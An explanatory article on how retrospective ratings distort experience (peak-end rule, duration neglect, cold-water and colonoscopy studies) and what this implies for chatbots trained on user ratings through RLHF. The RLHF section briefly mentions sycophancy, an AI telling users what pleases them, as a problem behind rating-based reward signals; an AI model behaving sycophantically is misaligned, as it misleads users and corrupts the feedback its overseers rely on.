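# Memory Distortions in Retrospective Ratings, and What AI Systems Could Learn from Them

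## Experienced quality, remembered quality and the ratings used in training

A retrospective rating is a single judgement of a whole experience, given after it ends, such as the stars for a hotel stay or the pain score after an operation. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have compared these ratings with ones the same people gave during the experience, and the two differ systematically. This difference also matters for artificial intelligence, because companies that build chatbots collect ratings from people and train their systems on some of them.

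In an invented example, a woman spends forty minutes with a chatbot trying to repair a spreadsheet for her tax return. The chatbot misreads the problem, proposes a formula that fails, proposes nearly the same formula again, and mixes up the columns. In the last five minutes it produces a fix, an apology and a warm, clear summary of what she has to do next, and she gives it five stars. Her rating may describe those last five minutes fairly, but whether it describes the whole session fairly depends on how the quality of an extended experience is defined. Psychologists and economists have proposed a fairly exact definition.

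### The experience as a curve

Suppose the woman had rated how the session felt every minute, on a scale from −5 (very bad) through 0 (neither good nor bad) to +5 (very good). Each report is a momentary rating, and plotted over time the ratings form a curve. Say she gave +1 for the first five minutes, −3 for the next thirty and +3 for the last five. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace such a curve continuously, and he defined the quantity of happiness between two points in time as the area between the curve and the zero line. For this session, the area is 5 − 90 + 15 = −70, an average of −1.75 per minute.

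Researchers have measured how people feel during an experience. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reviews studies in which hospital patients reported their discomfort every sixty seconds during a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) and people watching short films moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they found them. Several of these studies also tested whether the reporting itself changed people's later judgements, and found little or no effect.

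In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues call the value at one moment instant utility and the value of the whole curve total utility, or total experienced utility, shortened here to experienced utility. Remembered utility is the quality that the person later assigns to the episode from memory. An example early in the paper shows how much experienced and remembered utility can differ. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock each time he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between them. His case is extreme, but Kahneman and colleagues think ordinary people are closer to it than economists assume, because people can rely only on memory when choosing whether to repeat an experience.

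### Why the sum

Adding up moments is an intuitive way to score an episode, and the 1997 paper sets out what a person has to accept for it to be the right one. There are four conditions:

- Attaching a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Raising the rating of any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part of higher total utility raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after (this is separability).
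- If two episodes both improve by the same constant over equally long stretches, their order does not change (this makes differences between ratings meaningful, as differences in temperature are).

Given a technical assumption of continuity, the neutral-stretch, raising and separability conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is the momentary rating at time t and v is some function that never decreases and gives 0 the value 0. Because v need not be linear, a step from −4 to −5 can count for more than a step from −1 to −2. If the constant-improvement condition replaces separability, v drops out and total utility ranks episodes by the area under the curve of u(t). In both versions, only the time spent at each level matters, so the five good minutes at the end of the tax session count as much as they would have at the start.

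Two of the conditions together imply temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to the end of an episode never makes the episode better and adding pleasure never makes it worse. One condition is that adding a neutral stretch leaves an episode's total unchanged, and the other is that making moments worse can't raise the total. A painful ending is a neutral stretch with every moment made worse, so adding one can't raise the total. The same reasoning in reverse shows that adding pleasure can't lower it. Of all the principles, this is the one that the experiments on memory and pain challenge most.

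Temporal monotonicity also distinguishes the area, or total, from the average, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Adding ten mildly irritating minutes, at −1 each, to the tax session lowers the total from −70 to −80, as it should, but raises the average from −1.75 to −1.6. Because padding a bad episode with less bad minutes improves its average, the average is a safe measure of experienced utility only between episodes of about the same length. The total, however, needs a scale with a true zero. If the scale is relabeled to run from 1 to 11, with no neutral point marked, the same moments add up to 170 for the forty-minute session and 220 for the fifty-minute one, so the longer session looks better only because it is longer. Star ratings, which usually start at 1, have the same defect.

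Lay people seem to think of an overall rating as an average of momentary ratings. In Cojuharenco's (2007) *Lay intuitions about overall evaluations of experiences*, some participants listened to music, tasted chocolate or looked at images, rating each item and then the whole. Others could question a rater before guessing that person's overall rating, and won money if they guessed successfully. Those who thought in terms of the momentary ratings mostly wanted the average, and they rarely asked how long the experience had lasted. In the two image experiments, averaging the momentary ratings would have given a successful guess (within 7 points on a 100-point scale) in 37 of 48 attempts and 42 of 52. So an overall rating can follow the average closely, but each of those experiments drew on only four raters, who had just written down a number for every image, and the whole series lasted under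 two minutes.

Separability looks like the least plausible condition, because whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or working at a desk. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the condition applies to how moments feel, not to events. A walk after tennis feels worse, but the momentary rating already reflects this, so it needs no further adjustment. In the tax session, part of the pleasure of the final summary is relief after thirty bad minutes, which should be counted only in the +3 rating. The argument works only if the momentary ratings absorb all such effects and the scale keeps the same meaning throughout, which Kahneman and colleagues concede is doubtful when the situations differ radically, as between infancy and adulthood.

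### Two operations, three standards

Two operations come between the experience and the five stars. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) call them an operation of memory and an act of evaluation, and describe both as fallible. The woman with the spreadsheet may have forgotten that the chatbot offered the failed formula twice, or she may remember it but give it no weight when she picks a number.

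People can misjudge an experience even when memory plays little part. In an earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman, subjects saw a series of discomfort scores that another person had supposedly given at five-minute intervals during something unpleasant. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less aversive than 2-5-8, which violates temporal monotonicity because the longer series is the same episode with five more minutes of discomfort. The subjects had no experience of their own to misremember. Their error came from how they combined the numbers, which the peak-end rule describes as giving most of the weight to the worst and last moments. Reminding people of what happened can therefore correct forgetting, but it may do little for someone who has the facts and ignores them.

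The main experiment of 1993 shows how to check a later rating, and that the result depends on the measure it is checked against. Thirty-two students held one hand in water at 14 °C for sixty seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in water at the same temperature for sixty seconds, then kept it there for thirty more while the experimenters let the water warm to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still distinctly unpleasant. Throughout both trials, the students used a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. At sixty seconds, their discomfort was nearly the same in the two trials, at 8.44 and 8.34.

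One way to judge the later rating is to compare it with those momentary ratings. By that standard the students were wrong. On average, they said afterwards that the longer trial had caused less overall discomfort, though it included all the discomfort of the shorter trial and more.

The students' memories can also be compared with the recorded facts, and here the result was mixed. The students tended to say that the longer trial had been less cold at its worst moment, which was false according to the thermometer readings. They were right on average about its length, though six of them thought the longer trial had been the shorter one and nine noticed no difference. For a chatbot session, the transcript provides a similar record, showing how many answers were wrong and how long the user waited for a good one.

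Unlike the cold-water trials, the tax session can also be judged by its practical result, which is whether the spreadsheet gives the correct figure. That result can vary independently of experienced and remembered quality. The woman could recall every minute of the session accurately, give an honest five stars for a pleasant conversation, and file a wrong return. She could also have a miserable forty minutes, end up with a correct return, and think it well worth it. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this in their 1997 paper. Their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion for the case at hand, and they say that this doesn't cover all human outcomes. (Whether every departure from the sum is a mistake is another question.) People who use a chatbot for company probably want their ratings to meet a different standard than people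 who use it to fix a spreadsheet.

### How ratings train an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of turning human judgements into changes in a language model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a loop, with two phases that repeat. In a typical chatbot version it runs like this:

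1. The developers take a prompt, have the model write two replies, and ask a person which one is better. They do this many thousands of times.
2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. It gives each reply a score r, and the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, turns scores into predictions: the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95.
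3. They let the chatbot write replies to fresh prompts, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The thing they adjust is the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies. For a chatbot the policy is the language model itself.

A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. In the pure form of the loop, human judgements are the only information about what counts as good, so a systematic error in the judgements carries over into the scores.

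Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe from around the launch of ChatGPT as three stages: instruction tuning, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format from mostly human-written examples; training a reward model on pairs of replies; and training the chatbot against that reward model. Developers now also train heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and some train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) (sycophancy is the habit of telling users what pleases them) lists several questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. One update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up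 and thumbs-down clicks. How much a distorted rating can affect a model therefore depends on its weight among the other signals, and companies rarely publish those weights.

### Three points at which to collect a rating

Training data usually comes from comparing single replies, as in step 1 above. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that in practice almost everyone trains on such pairwise judgements, reduced to one chosen and one rejected reply. The rater can reread both texts on the screen, and one prompt with one reply normally counts as a complete episode, so there is little to remember. Raters can still misjudge what they read, but the side-by-side format may help with that too. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people who chose directly between a longer and a shorter painful episode, both described on paper, almost always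 avoided the extra pain, while most people who judged such episodes one at a time implicitly preferred the episode with more pain.

Users give a session rating, such as the five stars for the tax session, as soon as an interaction of many turns has ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, collects something similar. According to its documentation page *Data usage*, users may see the question "How is Claude doing this session?", though the present tense means the session could still be open. Anthropic records only the rating and says it cannot use the responses to train its models, so this example shows how companies collect such ratings but is not evidence that they train on them. Users can usually still scroll through the transcript, but after forty minutes on a problem they have little reason to reread it, so they answer from memory that is minutes old.

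A session rating covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which turns earned it. Kaufmann and colleagues call this problem credit assignment. The usual method assumes that an episode's value is the sum of the values of its steps, sometimes with later steps counting for less, much as Edgeworth measured total happiness by the area under a curve. This assumption fails when raters don't judge a conversation by adding up its turns.

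A delayed rating is collected days or weeks after the experience. The colonoscopy researchers asked patients to judge the procedure immediately and again after a month. AI companies have taken an interest more recently. In its April 2025 note *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it was revising its feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which could mean delayed ratings or something else, such as whether people keep using the product. After a month, the woman knows whether the tax office accepted her return, so she can judge the session by its practical result, which she could not do when the box appeared. But she has also forgotten most of the thirty bad minutes, and her memory of the session has had a month to change.

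## The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people rate a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last. Kahneman and several co-authors developed the rule in the early 1990s from studies of pain, discomfort and short films. Later experiments have shown that changing the end of an experience can change how people rate it afterward. It is harder to establish whether the last moment gets extra weight simply because it comes last, and psychologists disagree about this.

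### Two moments and a weight

Let P be the momentary rating at the most intense point of an episode, E the momentary rating at its close, and w a weight between 0 and 1. The rule predicts a retrospective rating R of

R = w·P + (1 − w)·E

With w = ½, the prediction is the midpoint between peak and end. The rest of the episode, including its length, drops out.

The formula is easy to work through with the discomfort scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, that Varey and Kahneman showed their subjects in 1992. The first two series in the table come from their study. The third, invented for comparison, is the first series in reverse order.

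| Series | Total | Average | Peak-end (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 8-5-2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the extra five minutes raises total discomfort from 15 to 19 but lowers the peak-end value from 8 to 6. Subjects judged the longer series much less aversive, in line with the peak-end value. The average also falls, but only from 5 to 4.75. Someone who averaged the scores would therefore slightly prefer the longer episode too, so the preference alone is weak evidence for the peak-end rule over averaging, and the size of the difference is better evidence. The reversed series would give a cleaner test, because totals and averages ignore order, while under the peak-end rule 8-5-2 is far milder than 2-5-8.

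Kahneman and colleagues report in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that an unweighted combination of peak and end accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in people's judgements across all the series in the study, which varied in length, intensity and trend. Adding duration raised the figure by only 3 points. The use of bare numbers probably improved the fit, because the highest and last numbers in a row are easier to identify than the peak and end of most experiences.

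Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman then studied experiences that people had themselves. Their subjects watched short plotless films, from penguins at play to an amputation, and rated their feelings continuously. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings again predicted their overall ratings well.

To apply the formula, a researcher has to decide how much time counts as the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman used the final rating of each film, while the hospital studies used the last three minutes of the procedure. The researcher also has to decide which moment is the peak when an experience has good and bad stretches. In the tax session, the woman's momentary ratings were +1 for the first five minutes, −3 for the next thirty and +3 for the last five, for an average of −1.75. Her worst and best moments are equally far from zero, so either could be the peak. With equal weights, the rule predicts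 0 if the peak is −3. If the peak is +3, it predicts +3, which appears to match her five stars. The rule is hard to refute if either choice is allowed, so a study of mixed experiences has to define the peak beforehand or treat the best and worst moments as separate predictors.

### The choice between two trials

The cold-water experiment tested the prediction with a choice between the sixty-second trial and the ninety-second one, in which the water warmed slightly at the end. The experimenter told the 32 male students to expect three trials and said that the study was about differences between the two hands. After each of the first two trials, the students spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. The experimenter then asked which trial they wanted to repeat as the third.

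Twenty-two of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose the longer trial, though none would have if they had wanted only to limit their pain. The order of the trials and the choice of hand made no difference. Discomfort fell by two points or more during the warming for 21 students, and 17 of them (81 per cent) chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the short trial. Popular accounts often say that about 80 per cent chose the longer trial, but that figure applies only to the 21 students who felt clear relief.

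The peak-end rule accounts for this split. The group's average discomfort was about 8.4 after sixty seconds in both trials, then fell by 2.65 points to about 5.7 in the longer one. If the sixty-second reading is the peak, averaging the peak and the end gives 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. For a student who felt no relief, peak and end are the same in both trials, so the rule predicts no preference.

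Whether a plain average would explain the choice as well as the peak-end rule depends on how quickly discomfort rose in the first minute. If it climbed gradually from zero to 8, the last thirty seconds were worse than the average of the first minute, and a student who averaged would pick the short trial. If it jumped to 8 almost at once, the milder ending lowered the average, and a student who averaged would pick the long trial, as the peak-end rule predicts.

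The dial that recorded discomfort might have drawn the students' attention to the worst and last moments, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial. Across both groups, 46 of 69 people chose it, or two in three, which is more convincing than either small sample alone.

The students' choices correlated strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall (0.80) and only weakly with which they thought had lasted longer (0.16). They made these comparisons after choosing, so the choice may have made their memories more consistent with it. One student compared the two durations and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues also consider the choice a mistake. They don't believe that a student with his hand in 14-degree water, offered a dry towel after sixty seconds, would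 turn it down for thirty seconds of slowly warming water.

### Two studies of patients

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman followed 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and afterwards judged how much pain they had felt in total. Their judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes, but only weakly, if at all, with how long the procedure took.

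The doctors and nurses in the room also judged each colonoscopy patient's discomfort, without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues (1993) report that the worst and final moments dominated these judgements too. The staff felt none of the pain, so how people remember their own pain can't fully explain the pattern.

Still, patients whose procedures ended painfully may have differed in other ways from those whose procedures ended gently. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the endings at random. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, enrolled 682 outpatients. Half had the usual procedure. For the other half, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which added time but little pain. The staff opened the sealed envelope containing each patient's assignment only when the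 instrument was fully inserted, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

| | Usual procedure | Gentler, longer ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight bad experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
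| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending lowered remembered discomfort by half a point, or about a tenth. Averaging the group means for worst and final pain gives a peak-end value of 5.3 for the usual procedure and 4.85 for the altered one, a drop of 0.45. Average pain dropped by only 0.2, a difference small enough to be chance, so the peak-end rule comes closer to the change in what patients remembered. This match is limited evidence for the rule, because patients rated their pain on an on-screen thermometer and their total discomfort on a paper line, and the two scales need not correspond.

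The same trial supports the rule less strongly when individual patients are compared. Average pain had the highest correlation with remembered discomfort, at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain, 0.33 for the last three minutes and 0.32 for the first three. Redelmeier and colleagues don't report a correlation for peak and end combined, but if worst pain and final pain were uncorrelated, the best weighted combination of the two would reach about 0.55. It would normally be lower if patients with a worse peak also tended to have a worse ending, which seems likely.

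These two results are compatible. Patients differ mostly in how much a colonoscopy hurts overall, and the average of all the readings captures that best. Random assignment balanced those differences between the groups and changed only the ending, so it shows how a gentler ending affects a patient's memory. The ending can have this effect without being the main reason patients' memories differ.

The effect on behaviour is much less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53 per cent of the altered group and 48 per cent of the other patients returned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds of returning were 18 per cent higher in the altered group, with a confidence interval from 13 per cent lower to 59 per cent higher. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, the increase was 41 per cent, with an interval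 from 2 to 96 per cent.

There is a good case for adjusting because, by chance, fewer people in the altered group had had an earlier colonoscopy (41 per cent against 47), and such people return more often. But an effect that appears only after adjustment, and whose interval nearly touches zero, is a weak basis for a policy. Almost all of the effect came from patients with little other reason to return, of whom 43 per cent came back after the gentler ending and 32 per cent after the usual one. Among those likely to return anyway, the figures were 72 and 71 per cent. Even a large effect would not settle whether doctors should prolong a procedure to improve how patients remember it, which is the subject of *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*.

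### Why these moments come to mind

The usual explanation is that people rate an experience by whatever they can remember most easily. An intense moment stands out, and the last moment has had the least time to fade. In *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues tested this account with lists of six words. Most lists had five neutral words and one unpleasant word, which could come first, last or in the middle. In the first experiment, 38 people rated the pleasantness of each list from 0 to 100, then typed the two words that came to mind most readily, followed by any others they could remember.

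People rated a list 15.7 points below the all-neutral lists when they recalled its unpleasant word, and 8.5 points below when they didn't. Ratings were lowest when the unpleasant word was among the first two words people typed. Because recall came after the rating, the experiment can't prove that the word came to mind while people were rating. But a later experiment made the unpleasant words more or less memorable, and the ratings changed as the account predicts.

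A list also got a lower rating when its unpleasant word came last than when it came in the middle, which is an end effect. Putting the word first lowered the rating by a similar margin, but the peak-end formula has no term for the beginning. If ratings depend on ease of retrieval, the formula should have one, because people also remember the start of a list better than its middle.

Retrieval also explains why an ending's advantage might not last. Montgomery and Unnava had people read about a holiday with good and bad incidents, such as an enjoyable festival and a bad sunburn. According to Aldrovandi and colleagues, people who gave ratings immediately preferred a holiday that improved, while those who gave them after a delay preferred one that got worse.

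Memory can't explain everything, though, because Varey and Kahneman's subjects had only a few numbers to take in, and most of the cold-water students knew which trial had lasted longer. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when people evaluate an extended experience, they represent it by a few transitions and singular moments, much as the visual system seems to describe an object by its boundaries. On this view, people may still remember the rest of the experience, but it doesn't affect their judgement.

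People who expect to give a rating may also form a verdict as they go along and report it later, without searching their memory of the episode. Psychologists raised this objection to memory-based accounts in the 1980s. The word-list subjects knew that a rating was coming, and their ratings still depended on position and recall, so expecting to judge doesn't remove the effect. But their lists lasted about ten seconds, and a forty-minute conversation gives people far more opportunities to revise a verdict.

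### How well the average does

The broadest test of the rule is a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, which pooled 174 effect sizes from many studies. The correlation between the peak-end value and the retrospective rating was 0.581 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), so about a third of the variation in ratings is associated with the peak-end value. The correlation held across the conditions they examined, and peak and end together predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend did.

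The plain average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end did. If a student's memory of a lecture correlates equally with its average and with its best and last minutes, the correlation alone doesn't show which the student used.

Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008), in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, identify two reasons why averages and peak-end values overlap. People differ in how strongly they react to the same things. Suppose one viewer rates three scenes of a film 2, 4 and 3, and a more excitable viewer rates them 4, 8 and 6. Their averages are 3 and 6, and their peak-end values are 3.5 and 7, so the second viewer scores twice as high on both measures. Feelings also usually persist from one minute to the next, so the last minute is a fair sample of those just before it. When both are true, the two measures rank experiences in much the same way, whichever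 one people use.

In *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 324 outpatients at a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine about the consultation itself, its high points and its close. The results show how closely such ratings can overlap. Trust in the physician correlated at 0.861 with the close, 0.839 with the consultation and 0.830 with the high points. Differences of two or three hundredths are weak evidence that the close mattered most, because patients answered all the questions at one sitting, and a patient who liked the doctor probably gave high marks to everything.

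A stricter test puts the three measures into one equation:

R = a + b·A + c·P + d·E

Here A is the average momentary rating, and P and E are the peak and end as before. In an episode of n equal moments, the last moment already makes up 1/n of the average. The coefficient d measures the ending's influence beyond that share, so if d is zero, the ending counts only as much as any other moment.

*Mental effort and discomfort* found that, at least in one demanding mental task, the peak, the end and the average each helped to predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, even after accounting for the other two. The total of the real-time ratings did not predict either memory.

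Good and bad feelings seem to follow different versions of the rule. About 1,800 American adults reported both kinds separately every evening for a week and then rated the week as a whole. For both, the average of the evening reports was by far the best predictor of the weekly rating. Adding the worst day, but not the last, improved the prediction for bad feelings, while adding the last day, but not the best, improved it for good feelings. A plausible reason is that people remember bad events better, so a bad day stands out, while good days blur together and the latest is the easiest to recall. A single scale from very bad to very good, like the one in the tax session, would not show this difference.

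### Do endings get extra weight?

The cold-water and colonoscopy results don't establish that a moment gets special weight because it comes last. Both experiments added a milder period to the end of a painful experience, which changed the final moment but also changed the average pain and its trend, and gave people some relief. Experiments published in 2016 reproduced the end effects but found evidence that other processes produced them. If so, a final moment has no extra influence merely because of its position.

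The rule has also failed some direct tests, and some of the evidence for it is weak. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford gave some trick-or-treating children a chocolate bar and others the same bar followed by bubblegum, and the children who got both were less satisfied. This appeared to strongly support the rule, since two sweets should please more than one, but the sample was small, with perhaps a 30 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

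Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, retested the peak-end rule with a Mars bar and a lollipop. In their first experiment, 560 people aged 2 to 97 gave the Mars bar alone an average of 5.72 on a seven-point scale, the Mars bar followed by the lollipop 5.76, and the reverse order 5.59. The data favoured no peak-end effect by about 12 to 1, and two further experiments with small gifts also found no effect. However, participants rated the sweets without having eaten them, so the experience was only the few seconds it took to receive a gift. The results are evidence against extending the rule to every pleasant event, but weaker evidence against applying it to long or painful ones.

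A film is a fairer test, because it takes time and evokes many feelings. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about fourteen minutes. The viewer plays an android whom two delighted scientists have just brought to life. Then one scientist kills the other and unplugs the android. The students retold the story, rated their feelings about the film overall, and then rated each part of their own retelling. They rated the whole film again about a week later.

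The film's ending did not dominate the students' overall ratings. They gave the last part 3.8 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), but they gave the whole film 5.9. Their rating of the last part did not significantly predict their rating of the whole, either immediately or a week later. Immediately after the film, the most positive moment was the best predictor and explained 42 per cent of the variation in overall ratings, compared with 29 per cent for the average. A week later, the average explained 46 per cent and the combination of peak and end explained 29 per cent.

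Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule does not extend to rich, everyday experiences, but one film and 40 students are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Their method may also have made the average of the part-ratings a better predictor of the overall rating. The students rated the parts from memory after rating the whole film, so a general impression of it could have influenced all eleven or so part-ratings. An average of those ratings reflects a shared impression more reliably than any single rating.

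Still, other studies point in the same direction. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (2020), Lim, Yoon and colleagues asked 66 men to rate the attractiveness of women in individual photographs, then showed them short series of the photographs and asked how satisfying each series was. The average of the individual ratings predicted satisfaction better than the peak-end rule did, though the peak and the end also helped predict it. Li and colleagues cite similar findings for whole days and for holidays of up to sixteen days.

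One reply to these criticisms is that the critics are disputing a stronger claim than anyone made for the rule. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues wrote that peak and end were surely not the only things that matter. They named how fast an experience improves or worsens as another factor, and they expected the first moments to dominate in some cases. They also thought that the peak might stop counting when a hopeful experience ends in disappointment.

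A second reply is that people may be using only the peak and the end, even if the average of all moments predicts their ratings about as well. To average an experience exactly, a person needs a record of every moment, and nobody keeps one for a fourteen-minute film, let alone a holiday. Alaybek and colleagues call the peak-end rule an efficient heuristic, a shortcut that gets most of the answer for little effort. If people use this shortcut, the average's success may be a by-product. It is equally possible that people use the average and the peak-end rule's success is the by-product, and we can't tell which from correlations.

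Experiments that keep the moments the same and change only their order are a better test of whether endings get extra weight. Order doesn't affect a total or an average, so any difference in ratings has to come from position. The word-list experiments fit this design fairly well, since the unpleasant words appeared in every position. The last position got some extra weight, though not a great deal, and the first also got extra weight. The claim that endings never get extra weight therefore looks wrong, at least for ratings made within seconds. The popular version of the peak-end rule, in which the ending outweighs nearly everything else, has even less support.

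### When an ending can dominate

An ending changes the rating only if it feels different from what came before. In the cold-water experiment, most students who felt the pain ease chose the longer trial, while those who felt little change were split. By this logic, a friendly goodbye should have almost no effect after a conversation that was friendly throughout, but it could have a larger effect after half an hour of irritation.

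In a review of the evidence, Li and colleagues propose that the peak-end rule predicts ratings better, relative to the average, as feelings become stronger and the experience divides more clearly into parts. The results fit this fairly well, since the rule has done better with cold water and colonoscopies than with holidays, photographs and sweets. But this pattern comes from comparing separate studies, and none of those described here varied both factors to see which one was responsible. Mixed experiences also raise the problem of two peaks, since a vivid good moment in the middle can compete with a bad ending, as it may have done in the android film.

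Memory load is another factor. Lim and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the peak-end pattern disappeared when nothing distracted people from the sequence, or when they saw it as a graph instead of a string of numbers. In their own work, a model that used only a recent stretch of pictures predicted ratings of long sequences better than one that used every picture. They also found that how quickly earlier pictures lost influence varied with a person's working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a few seconds. Ratings of long, busy experiences should therefore favour the ending, provided people give them soon afterwards.

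Several of these conditions hold in the tax session. The last five minutes were quite unlike the thirty before them, the session was too long to hold in mind, and the rating box appeared immediately afterward. But the woman's feelings were mild compared with those during a colonoscopy, and they mixed irritation with relief. The ending also gave her the working formula she had come for. Her five-star rating alone isn't enough to tell whether she gave those minutes so much weight because they solved her problem, because they came last, or because the apology was warm.

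## Duration neglect

Under the peak-end rule, ten bad minutes and forty bad minutes get the same rating if their worst moments are equally bad and their last moments are too. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, define duration neglect as "little or no independent effect of duration" on people's later ratings. The word "independent" matters because a long experience may also feel worse from minute to minute, which can affect its rating even if length has no effect of its own.

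### Why an average leaves out length

Suppose a person rates an episode of n moments by a weighted average:

R = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the momentary ratings, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. If every moment is rated −3, R is −3 whether the episode has ten moments or forty, while the total goes from −30 to −120. The peak-end rule is the special case in which all the weight falls on the peak and the end. A plain average, with every weight equal to 1/n, also leaves out length, so evidence of duration neglect does not by itself support the peak-end rule.

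Fredrickson and Kahneman use a series of painful daily injections to show what is wrong with averaging pain. Most people would agree that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth, which implies that suffering adds up. But if all the injections are equally painful, the average is the same for nine as for seven.

The cold-water choice, in which most students preferred the longer trial, does not prove duration neglect. *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000) describes a hypothetical person who adds up all the discomfort and the change at the end. For the series 2-5-8 that gives 15 + 3 = 18, and for 2-5-8-4 it gives 19 − 4 = 15. This person counts every minute and still prefers the longer episode, because the improvement at the end outweighs the extra discomfort. To show that people ignore length, an experiment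 has to vary length and test whether ratings change with it.

### Short and long versions of the same film

Fredrickson and Kahneman varied the length of twelve plotless films, six pleasant and six unpleasant, each of which showed much the same thing from start to finish. The short version of each film was roughly the first third of the long one. Thirty-two students each saw six films in the short version and the other six in the long version. They rated their feelings moment by moment on a scale from −7 to +7, and after each film they marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall.

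| | Unpleasant, short | Unpleasant, long | Pleasant, short | Pleasant, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (seconds) | 28.8 | 84.2 | 36.5 | 110.5 |
| Most extreme momentary rating | −3.33 | −4.60 | 3.05 | 3.74 |
| Average over the last 10 seconds | −2.96 | −4.00 | 2.61 | 2.30 |
| Overall displeasure or pleasure (0–100) | 55.2 | 65.3 | 49.7 | 52.9 |

Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised overall pleasure ratings by three points, which could easily be chance. Two of the six clips were rated lower in the long version. A clip of waves breaking on a beach was rated 51 points at 29 seconds and 45 at 100 seconds. The average momentary rating stayed above zero throughout, so the extra waves were pleasant too, and the lower overall rating breaks temporal monotonicity. But only 16 students saw each version, so the result for any one clip is shaky.

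The longer versions of the unpleasant clips scored ten points worse, but they also felt worse as they went on, so the difference is not clear evidence against duration neglect. Twenty other viewers watched the long versions. When asked about the unpleasant clips, they answered 72 per cent of the time that their feelings had got worse and 83 per cent of the time that the content had not changed. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman accounted for the peak and the end, the remaining correlation between length and overall displeasure was −0.02. They treat this figure with caution, partly because a longer clip has more time to produce an extreme reading.

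Comparing two other correlations gives more convincing evidence. Among the unpleasant clips, length correlated at 0.41 with the worst momentary rating but at only 0.26 with overall displeasure. If the students had been adding up their displeasure from moment to moment, length should have correlated more strongly with the overall rating than with any single momentary rating. A remaining weakness is that the line for overall ratings had a fixed end, so a student who gave a short clip 55 could not mark a long one as three times as bad.

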